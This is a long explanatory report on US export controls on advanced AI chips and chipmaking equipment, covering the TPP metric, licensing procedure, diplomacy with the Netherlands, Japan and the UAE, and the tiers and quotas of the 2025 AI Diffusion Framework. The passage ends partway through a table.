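# Export controls, AI diplomacy and the AI Diffusion Framework: can the United States keep a lead by deciding who gets advanced chips and models?

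## How an export control on AI chips works and what it is meant to achieve

An export control is a rule that requires a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such rules to the specialised chips that supply most of the processing power, or compute, behind artificial intelligence (AI). China is the main target, but the rules also cover many other countries, because a chip sold in one country can be moved to another and because a company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia.

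The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, and it has changed them often. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide system of country tiers and quotas. In May 2025 it announced it would not enforce the Framework, and in November 2026 it removed most of it from the regulations. The underlying licensing procedure has changed much less.

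### Why compute matters, and why governments control chips

Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it. In training, they run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers it learns. Once the model is trained, every answer takes more compute, so the stock of chips limits how many people or software agents can use it at once.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the Framework, describes training as work done on large clusters of advanced chips and quotes BIS's view that the number of operations used in training is "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. The Framework set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.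 If a training run achieves 40% of that peak, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, and 32,000 of them would need three months. At up to 700 watts each, those chips would draw about 22 megawatts before any cooling, and a project of that size is hard to hide or improvise.

The proxy is rough because better training methods achieve the same result with fewer operations, so a fixed stock of chips can do more each year. A chip shortage slows a developer and raises its costs, but the developer still knows how to build the model.

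That knowledge is much harder to control. Researchers publish it, and engineers take it with them when they change jobs. Model weights are files, and according to Gibson Dunn, BIS worried that anyone with a copy could instantly send them anywhere in the world. Chips are physical objects that a seller can count and a customs officer can find, and very few companies can make the best ones.

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the AI chips sold on the open market. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them, using a process named 4N for the H100, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. TSMC in turn relies on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung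 in South Korea and Micron in the United States. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* explains that AI chips often stand idle until data arrive, so the speed of the memory limits overall speed. In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to certain high-bandwidth memory.

A government can apply pressure at each narrow point in the chain. Gibson Dunn counts four that BIS chose in October 2022: chips, the equipment for making them, the parts of that equipment, and the software for designing chips and equipment. But four of the seven companies just named are foreign, and most of the physical production happens outside the United States, so a purely domestic law would not reach it.

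### The law and its reach abroad

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress, summarises the powers the Act confers. The President may regulate exports to protect national security and support foreign policy, and must do so primarily through the Commerce Department. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, and may require licenses for them. It alone investigates violations and enforces the controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

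The EAR cover goods in the United States, goods of American origin anywhere, and, under foreign direct product rules, some goods that foreign companies make abroad. The rule for advanced computing covers a foreign-made chip if it meets the performance limits and either is the direct product of specified American technology or software or comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Gibson Dunn notes that most of the world's advanced chips still depend on some American software or technology. So American law can apply to a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Thailand.

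In 2023 BIS applied this rule to chips bound for particular groups of countries. The BIS *AI Diffusion Rule* text of January 2025 extended it worldwide. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it removed most of the rest of the Framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip sold freely to a buyer in Germany therefore remains subject to the EAR when the buyer resells it. However, Gibson Dunn thought that BIS's use of these rules had "arguably" far outpaced its ability to enforce them outside the United States.

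### Measuring a chip

The regulations need a number that separates an AI chip from an ordinary one. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) supplied it under the name total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation computes A × B + C, which makes up nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network. Manufacturers count it as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Because the formula includes bit length, a chip that handles 16-bit numbers at a given speed gets the same score as one that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast.

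For the H100, Nvidia's data sheet gives 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips zeros in the network and, according to Nvidia's technical description of the chip, doubles its speed. BIS counts only dense calculation, so the figure must be halved to 1,979. Nvidia already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the only remaining step is to multiply by the bit length: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit figure gives the same result, since 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832.

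The main threshold in the 2023 text is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under the strictest category if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a buyer could link many small, efficient chips to replace one large one. A lower band covers somewhat weaker data-center chips. Neither band covers chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as most gaming cards.

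BIS also adds up TPP across many chips. The Framework's national quotas used this total, as does the November 2026 rule, which sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic performance and leaves out memory. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which just fits into one H100's 80 gigabytes. To produce one word-fragment for one user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes, which takes about 21 milliseconds at the data sheet's 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at peak speed. Operators narrow this gap by serving many users at once, but a chip with a modest TPP and fast memory can still be much better at running models than its TPP suggests.

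### One shipment, step by step

Suppose that in late November 2026 a Californian company wants to ship 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian firm's data center in Johor, Malaysia. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists the questions the exporter must answer, in order, and includes a flow chart. According to a guide by RPI, an American university, the exporter's duties depend on five types of facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and the conduct of the parties.

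The exporter first classifies the product. The H100 falls under entry 3A090.a of the Commerce Control List, and a server built around it generally falls under a companion entry for computers. Many ordinary goods are subject to the EAR but not on the list. These fall into a residual category, EAR99, and usually need no license unless the country, recipient or use is restricted.

Under the EAR, the exporter next identifies the country of ultimate destination and checks the reason for control against a chart of countries. For AI chips the reason is "regional stability". According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires a license for exports to three groups of countries. Country Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, while D:1 and D:4 include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and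 Brazil because of the risk of diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to someone not authorised to have them. The Johor shipment therefore needs a license. It would not need one if an American company owned the data center and the exporter filed certain reports.

An export may need a license because of who the end user is, even if the destination alone would not require one. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this test to November 2023. Exports to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau need a license wherever the company operates, so the requirement covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt as well as its parent. BIS restated this in 2026 because its decision not to enforce the Framework had left exporters unsure whether the older rule still applied. Exporters must also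 check the Entity List, which names specific organisations to which exports need a license.

Export controls can also depend on the end use. For decades US law restricted exports for uses such as nuclear weapons, whoever the buyer was. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a license requirement where the exporter has "knowledge" that a data center will give a company from a D:5 country or Macau access to a significant volume of compute. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable. The 1,000 chips in Johor come to 15.8 million TPP, above the threshold of 12 million, so a plan to rent all of them to a Chinese company would trigger this requirement, even if the data center were in Germany.

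Until then, the controls had mostly not covered remote use, in which the customer receives results but no chip crosses a border. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites an advisory opinion from January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR.

Once a license requirement applies, the exporter checks for a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, for instance, requires the exporter to have its headquarters in the United States or a listed partner country and no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Another exception, for advanced compute manufacturing, lets private companies receive chips for developing, producing or storing chips. It does not cover training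 AI models, so a data center in Johor could not use it for that purpose.

If no exception applies, the company must apply for a license from BIS, which consults other departments. The outcome depends heavily on whether BIS presumes approval, presumes denial, or weighs the facts of each application case by case. In 2023 BIS set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval for most other buyers. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved certain chips for China, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Selling these chips to China still requires a license, but approval, which had been nearly impossible to get, is now negotiable.

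The duties continue after delivery. A license can carry conditions; those for the China sales, printed in the Federal Register, require the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* (2017) lists prohibitions on breaking the terms of a license and on going ahead with a transaction while knowing of a violation. A resale to another country, or to another company in the same country, can need its own license. Under the BIS rule of November 2026, a change of use can also need one. If the Johor operator begins with Malaysian customers and a year later rents a significant volume to a Chinese one, the operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get a license.

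### Two aims that pull against each other

In 2023, BIS wrote that China sought advanced chips and supercomputers to develop AI models and surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS hoped its controls would prevent or limit the use of this technology for weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance.

The other aim is to have the rest of the world build on American technology. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release that uses the current administration's name for AI, describes the United States as committed both to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and to keeping sensitive technology from those who would threaten the country. The reasons for wanting adoption are partly commercial, since foreign sales help pay for the next generation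 of chips, and partly strategic. Engineers who learn Nvidia's software tend to stay with it, and a country that depends on American chips has a reason to accept American conditions.

The 2018 Act contains the same tension. It permits restrictions on exports but also states that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Under the Act, BIS must report to Congress each year on how its controls affect that leadership.

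Controls can discourage adoption of American technology. In a comment that BIS summarised in 2023, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace those that American companies could no longer sell. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. Another commenter argued that the rules were so complex that cautious firms would "over-comply" and give up legitimate trade. BIS disagreed about the complexity but simplified some provisions. Adoption can also make it harder to deny chips to China, since each additional data center abroad is another place where chips can go missing or a Chinese customer can rent them.

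How serious the conflict is depends on what a refused buyer does next. If nobody else can supply enough good chips, the buyer waits or accepts American conditions, and the United States loses little by refusing. If Chinese suppliers can fill the order, the United States loses both the customer and its leverage. This can vary by country and by year, which is one reason people who agree on both aims still disagree about particular rules.

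The tradeoff is sharpest for sales to China itself, which keep Chinese developers on American hardware and software but also give them the compute that the controls are meant to withhold.

### What a "lead" could mean

Both aims serve an American lead in AI, and there are at least three ways to measure one.

The first is a country's share of the world's compute. An analyst estimates how many AI chips exist, weights them by performance, and works out what fraction each country has. This is difficult because a country can "have" chips in different senses. If an American company owns a data center in Johor and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chips are Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Denial is mostly meant to restrict use, which is the hardest of the three to observe.

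A second measure is how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. It counts the time from when an American model first reaches a given score on a test to when a Chinese model matches it. The result varies with the test and leaves out any model that a laboratory has not released. A six-month gap also represents a larger difference in capability when progress is fast.

The third, share of world use, belongs to the second aim. It can mean share of users, of revenue or of the volume of text that models process. Chips and models need separate figures. For example, if a Brazilian bank runs a Chinese open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) on Nvidia chips, it adds to the American share of chips and the Chinese share of models.

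A single decision can move these measures in opposite directions. If Nvidia sells 100,000 chips to a Chinese cloud company, the American share of the chip market goes up, the American share of the world's compute goes down, and the gap between the best American and Chinese models may shrink a year later.

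## 2022 to 2024: controls on China and the effort to bring allies along

For years the United States took a "sliding scale" approach to chips, aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of China. Sullivan (2022) dropped that approach in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a speech he gave that September as President Biden's adviser. He said that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of ...".

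Under a sliding scale, the limit on what China may buy rises as American technology improves. To make the lead as large as possible, officials can instead keep the limit fixed, so that each new generation of American chips widens the gap. Sullivan was speaking of a lead in chips. He named AI only as one of several computing technologies and set no goal for AI models. He also said that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and argued that export controls could be a "new strategic asset" for harming an adversary.

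### The rules of October 2022

BIS published its new rules three weeks later, on 7 October. According to Steptoe's *BIS issues expansive new rules targeting China*, senior officials hailed them as a paradigm shift.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rules on military and human rights grounds, writing that China was using supercomputers and AI to speed up military planning, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. Earlier controls had mostly depended on whether an exporter knew that a buyer was working on weapons. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industry, made that hard to know, so BIS applied the license requirement to the whole country.

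The military aim stated in the rules requires stricter enforcement than Sullivan's aim of keeping a lead in AI. A weapons laboratory can probably do much of its work on a few thousand chips, so even a small leak could defeat the military aim. A lead in AI depends on each country's total supply of chips, which a few thousand more would hardly change.

A chip needed a license for China if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure of processing speed that BIS later named TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had evidently set the thresholds so that the A100 just met both. In August it had already told Nvidia by letter that the A100 and H100 needed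 licenses for China, and the October rules made that a general requirement.

BIS also wanted to keep China from making such chips at home. It listed eleven kinds of deposition equipment, which lays down the thin films inside a chip. It required a license for any item subject to the EAR, even an ordinary one, that an exporter knew was going to a Chinese plant making advanced chips. BIS defined these as logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, working memory with features of 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. American citizens and companies needed a license even to service foreign-made machines in those plants.

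Other provisions dealt with supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second on 64-bit numbers) within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS also extended the license requirement to many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology if they were destined for any of 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek.

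BIS would presume denial for most applications, but it would review applications for plants in China case by case if the owner was headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. This exception mattered to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which all have plants in China. BIS expected about 1,700 additional license applications a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called the chip control unilateral and promised to replace it if a multilateral regime adopted its own. The obvious candidate was the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on goods with military uses. But it decides by consensus, so Russia, a member, could block any new control. American officials therefore had to approach the important suppliers one at a time.

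### The A800, the H800 and the rules of October 2023

A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by changing one. In November 2022 it introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, which had the A100's arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023. It kept the H100's full TPP, but Nvidia cut the link speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 and removed most of the 64-bit performance, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

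Slower links hurt training most, because the chips must constantly exchange results. An H800 takes two and a quarter times as long as an H100 to move the same data. Programmers can hide much of that delay by having the chips calculate while data are in transit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report of December 2024.

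Nvidia, which had the most to lose, broke no rule when it designed a chip within weeks to fit under the exact limit BIS had published. In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links and adopted the tests still in use, TPP and performance density. Both the A800 and the H800 exceeded the new limits. That December Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limit and still allow AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

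Nvidia nevertheless designed another chip for China, the H20. The 2023 rules exempt a data-center chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 from the license requirement if its performance density is below 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. Its memory, at 4 terabytes per second, is faster than the H100's, which makes it well suited to running models. BIS's 2023 formula closed the gap in its first one but did not account for memory.

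The 2022 rules applied to chips going to China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country could buy H100s without a license. In October 2023, BIS began to consider the location of the buyer's ultimate parent as well as the chips' destination. This headquarters test blocked purchases by openly Chinese subsidiaries, but it didn't stop front companies that concealed their owners from buying chips, or Chinese customers from renting them from someone else.

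BIS also required licenses for exports to more than 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar and Vietnam. It had begun with the Middle East a few months earlier, when Nvidia told investors that it needed licenses for some customers there. BIS presumed approval for most buyers in these countries, but the requirement still let officials see each large order and delay it. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that officials were slowing licenses for large shipments to the Gulf while they reviewed the security risks.

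### Chipmaking equipment, The Hague and Tokyo

American companies make many of the machines in a chip plant, but the lithography machines come from ASML and, at the lower end of the market, from Nikon and Canon in Japan. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, competes with American firms in other equipment. If the United States restricted sales on its own, its companies would lose Chinese customers to these rivals and China would still get machines.

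American officials asked both governments for matching controls and reached an understanding with them in January 2023. The governments did not publish its terms. From 23 July, Japan required licenses to export 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection. Its rules did not name China, but they required individual licenses for most destinations and simplified the procedure for 42 friendly countries and territories.

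The Dutch government announced its plan for new export controls on 8 March 2023 and applied it from 1 September, on "national security grounds", according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*. ASML had never shipped its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The new rules covered the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which put water between the lens and the silicon to print finer lines. These machines can print features of about 38 nanometres in one exposure, and a plant can make 7-nanometre-class chips with them by printing a layer in several passes.

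The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) explains that a Dutch exporter must name the destination and final destination, and that the customs authority can attach conditions to a license and revoke it if the exporter breaks them. The license requirement covers all exports outside the European Union. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), ministers stressed that they judged each application on its merits and had not imposed a ban. BIS, by contrast, presumed it would deny licenses for Chinese-owned plants, so the two governments could list the same machine and still reach different decisions about it.

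The Dutch rules of 2023 covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later models but left out two older ones, the 1970i and 1980i, that can also help make advanced chips. American controls normally apply to a foreign-made machine only if American parts make up a certain share of its value, often 25%. In October 2023 BIS reduced that share to zero for these two models when they were going to advanced Chinese plants, unless the exporting country had its own control on them. The Netherlands adopted one on 7 September 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* describes how ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licenses for the two models. The American rule had given the Dutch government a reason to adopt its own control, since doing so restored its authority over ASML's exports of these machines.

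Servicing was harder to settle. Lithography machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance, so a government that stops servicing can gradually disable machines a Chinese plant already owns. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reports that in April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to order an end to servicing of sensitive machines sold before the controls. China's commerce minister had just asked the Dutch to let servicing continue and "uphold the spirit of contract", as Export Compliance Daily's *China Tells Netherlands to Continue Servicing Chip Tools, Pushes Back on Controls* (2024) recounts.

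China provided 29% of ASML's sales in 2023, and servicing provided about a fifth of its total revenue, according to BusinessLIVE (2024). A Reuters analysis in the Taipei Times (2024) found that the Dutch government was reluctant to make a blanket decision but likely to approve Chinese maintenance requests slowly and deny them quickly. Later that year Bloomberg reported that the government would let the licenses for servicing the best DUV machines lapse, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*, which adds that Washington had threatened to act alone if the Dutch and Japanese did not act.

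In December 2024 BIS again extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made chip equipment, but it exempted exports from about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. From 1 April 2025, the Dutch required export licenses for inspection machines designed to find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller. *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* (Van Gerven, 2025) links this requirement to the American update.

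By 2026 many members of Congress thought cooperation had not gone far enough. The MATCH Act was introduced in the House on 2 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. It would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their products through the foreign direct product rule. The bill's sponsors want to keep adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment they cannot build themselves, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

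Supporters at times overstate the gap. The Netherlands and Japan have both had license requirements since 2023, though the Vandenberg Coalition, an advocacy group, says in its *STATEMENT* that they have no matching restrictions. The remaining differences are over older DUV machines, how strictly each government judges applications, and servicing. The Dutch had apparently not ended servicing completely, since the bill would ban ASML from servicing machines already in China.

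ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). This counts against the bill only if China would try less hard to build those tools while it could still buy from ASML. ASML also has a commercial interest, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts the amount at risk at up to $9 billion.

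The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach over companies outside the United States. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and consider countermeasures with the EU. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, takes those details from Bloomberg and Reuters.

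*Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 December that Congress had since put the MATCH Act into its annual defence bill and that Sjoerdsma was again lobbying in Washington. After almost four years, the allies agree on much of the list of machines but disagree openly about who should decide whether a sale can go ahead.

### Microsoft and G42

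American officials were also negotiating with the Gulf states, which wanted to buy chips and had needed American licenses to do so since 2023. These talks were not about equipment for China, because the Gulf states made none that China needed.

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. The company had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese firms. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's ties to China. The company denied wrongdoing, sold its Chinese holdings and said it would replace its Chinese hardware.

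That April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed what they called the first assurance agreement of its kind, negotiated with the American and Emirati governments, with binding commitments on security and the responsible use of AI.

Microsoft still needed export licenses after the deal. Axios reported in December 2024 that the government had approved chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE, provided Microsoft kept out staff from arms-embargoed countries and from organisations on the Entity List. Microsoft later disclosed that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country under Biden-era licenses.

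By having Microsoft operate the chips, officials gained a company they could inspect, fine and deny future licenses. They also got G42 to give up Chinese suppliers, which no chip rule required. Some of these promises are easier to check than others, since an inspector can see whether a Huawei server is still in a rack but not whether an engineer has passed on what he learned. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in 2024 that Congress had not received a full briefing on the arrangement.

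The case persuaded officials that they could use access to chips to change another country's behaviour. Settling terms for one company had also taken many months of attention from senior people in two governments, and dozens of other companies were planning data centers abroad.

### Approved data centers and memory chips

On 30 September 2024, BIS created a standard procedure for approving data centers in countries where advanced chips needed a license, excluding countries under a US arms embargo. The procedure was a version of its validated end user (VEU) program, which since 2007 had allowed trusted companies in China and later India to receive certain goods without a separate license for each shipment.

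Operators that applied had to describe their owners, current and expected customers, physical and computer security, and ties to countries of concern. Several government departments would review each application together, and BIS could ask the host government for assurances. Approved operators had to file regular reports and admit American inspectors. In exchange, exporters could ship chips to them without further licenses.

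The program turned much of what officials had asked of Microsoft and G42 into published conditions. But it was voluntary, and operators in countries where chips needed no license had little reason to apply. BIS judged one operator at a time, and the program set no limit on the total compute a country could accumulate.

In December 2024 BIS turned to a different gap, high-bandwidth memory. A Chinese company that designed its own processor still had to get this memory from one of the three main makers, none of them Chinese. BIS controlled any stack with a memory bandwidth density above 2, calculated as its speed in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. An HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres, for a density of about 7. Every stack then in production was over the limit. BIS used a foreign direct product rule to cover the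 Korean suppliers as well.

The control covered memory stacks sold separately but not those already built into a finished processor, so Nvidia could keep selling Chinese customers the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory. Chinese companies also had long advance warning. Reuters had reported in August that Huawei and others were stockpiling Samsung's memory because they expected restrictions. Much the same had happened with lithography machines, which ASML could keep shipping for months after the January 2023 understanding.

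By then, a data center in Abu Dhabi needed a license for its H100s, while one in Malaysia, Singapore or India did not. Smugglers could operate from any of the countries that didn't require a license, and Chinese companies could legally rent chips there that the headquarters test kept them from buying. Biden administration officials concluded that they had to control advanced chips everywhere, with easier terms for close allies. They could instead have extended the license requirement only to the few countries that carried the most risk, as BIS eventually did in November 2026.

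## January 2025: what the AI Diffusion Framework allowed each country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a license to export the strongest AI chips to any country, including close allies. Its exceptions, quotas and approval programs determined how many chips each buyer could get.

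### Why BIS limited quantities

The earlier controls withheld even small numbers of chips from China because BIS thought the Chinese military could use them. With the Framework, BIS focused on clusters large enough to train the most advanced AI models, in any country.

BIS argued that exporting such models, or the chips to produce them, creates some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country. It also accepted that much of the benefit of AI would be lost unless trustworthy foreign companies could get chips in large quantities. American developers might also need big clusters abroad to stay ahead.

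BIS therefore wanted the largest clusters to be in countries where diversion was less likely, and other countries to have enough chips for models somewhat behind the best. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the chips could be sent without a license. With a worldwide license requirement, officials could at least see where the chips were going. BIS also expected that slowing the spread of the technology would give officials time to study the risks of each generation of models.

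The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet from the same day, added the industrial aim that the United States should not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". A company can serve foreign customers from data centers in Virginia, but many customers and governments want the data centers in their own country. The percentage limits described below divided American cloud companies' compute between home and abroad.

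The worldwide requirement applied only to chips in the strictest category, such as the H100. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count against the quotas. Since the H20 runs models well, a country that had used up its quota could still have added capacity to serve users. BIS also exempted the most powerful gaming cards outside the arms-embargoed countries, because manufacturers don't design or market them for data centers. The rule separately required licenses for the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models.

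### The three tiers

Analysts call the Framework's three groups of countries Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares them to first class, coach and no ticket.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that these places had measures to prevent advanced technology from being diverted, and that their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served common security and foreign policy interests. BIS did not publish an assessment of any country on either point.

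Buyers in Tier 1 could get unlimited chips under a new license exception. The owner of the chips signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass them to anyone outside Tier 1 or rent them to companies from outside Tier 1 for training the most advanced models. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS only if the owner was receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

Tier 3 was Country Group D:5 plus Macau. It included China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Venezuela, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. BIS kept its existing rules for these countries, with a presumption of denial for license applications.

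Every other country was in Tier 2, which put Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and Brazil in the same group as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The framework also divided NATO, placing 19 of its 32 members in Tier 2. Fourteen of these also belong to the European Union: Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. The other five were Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey. Austria and Malta, which are in the EU but not NATO, were also in Tier 2. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in Tier 1.

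The Framework's effect on a country depended on the rules it already faced. Poland and Malaysia went from no limit to a quota. The Gulf states already needed licenses, so a published quota with a presumption of approval was in one respect an improvement for them.

To use the Tier 1 exception, a buyer had to be located in a Tier 1 country and its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in one. A Polish bank's data center in Frankfurt would not have qualified, because Poland was in Tier 2. Without the condition on parents, a company from any Tier 2 country could have set up a German subsidiary, bought chips there without limit and used them remotely from home. The Polish bank could still have applied for a license, and BIS said it would presume approval for buyers located in Tier 1. A Chinese company's subsidiary faced a presumption of denial wherever it was located.

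### Small orders

A Tier 2 buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips in a calendar year without a license. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit was equivalent to 1,699 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, that many H100s would take nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations, the Framework's threshold for the most advanced models.

BIS counted shipments to all companies with the same ultimate parent toward one limit, so a group could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries. The exception covered only direct shipments from the exporter to the owner, which ruled out distributors. The buyer had to certify that it was still under its limit for the year, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days. The exporter also had to notify BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more.

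According to the White House, the "overwhelming majority of chip orders" were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. But a few very large orders can still account for most of the chips.

These chips did not count against a country's quota, so the country could receive more than its national limit. Ten unrelated companies that each used the full exception for three years would together have received 807 million TPP, slightly more than the country's whole three-year allocation. BIS relied largely on signed statements to establish that buyers were unrelated.

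Chips shipped under the exception for manufacturing and storage did not count either, but each plant had to record the controlled chips it received and shipped, and update those records at least every six months.

### The country allocation

A buyer without special status needed a license to get more chips. BIS would presume approval until the buyer's country reached its allocation of 790 million TPP total for 2025 through 2027. After that, it would deny applications.

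| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of one chip | 15,832 | 36,000 |
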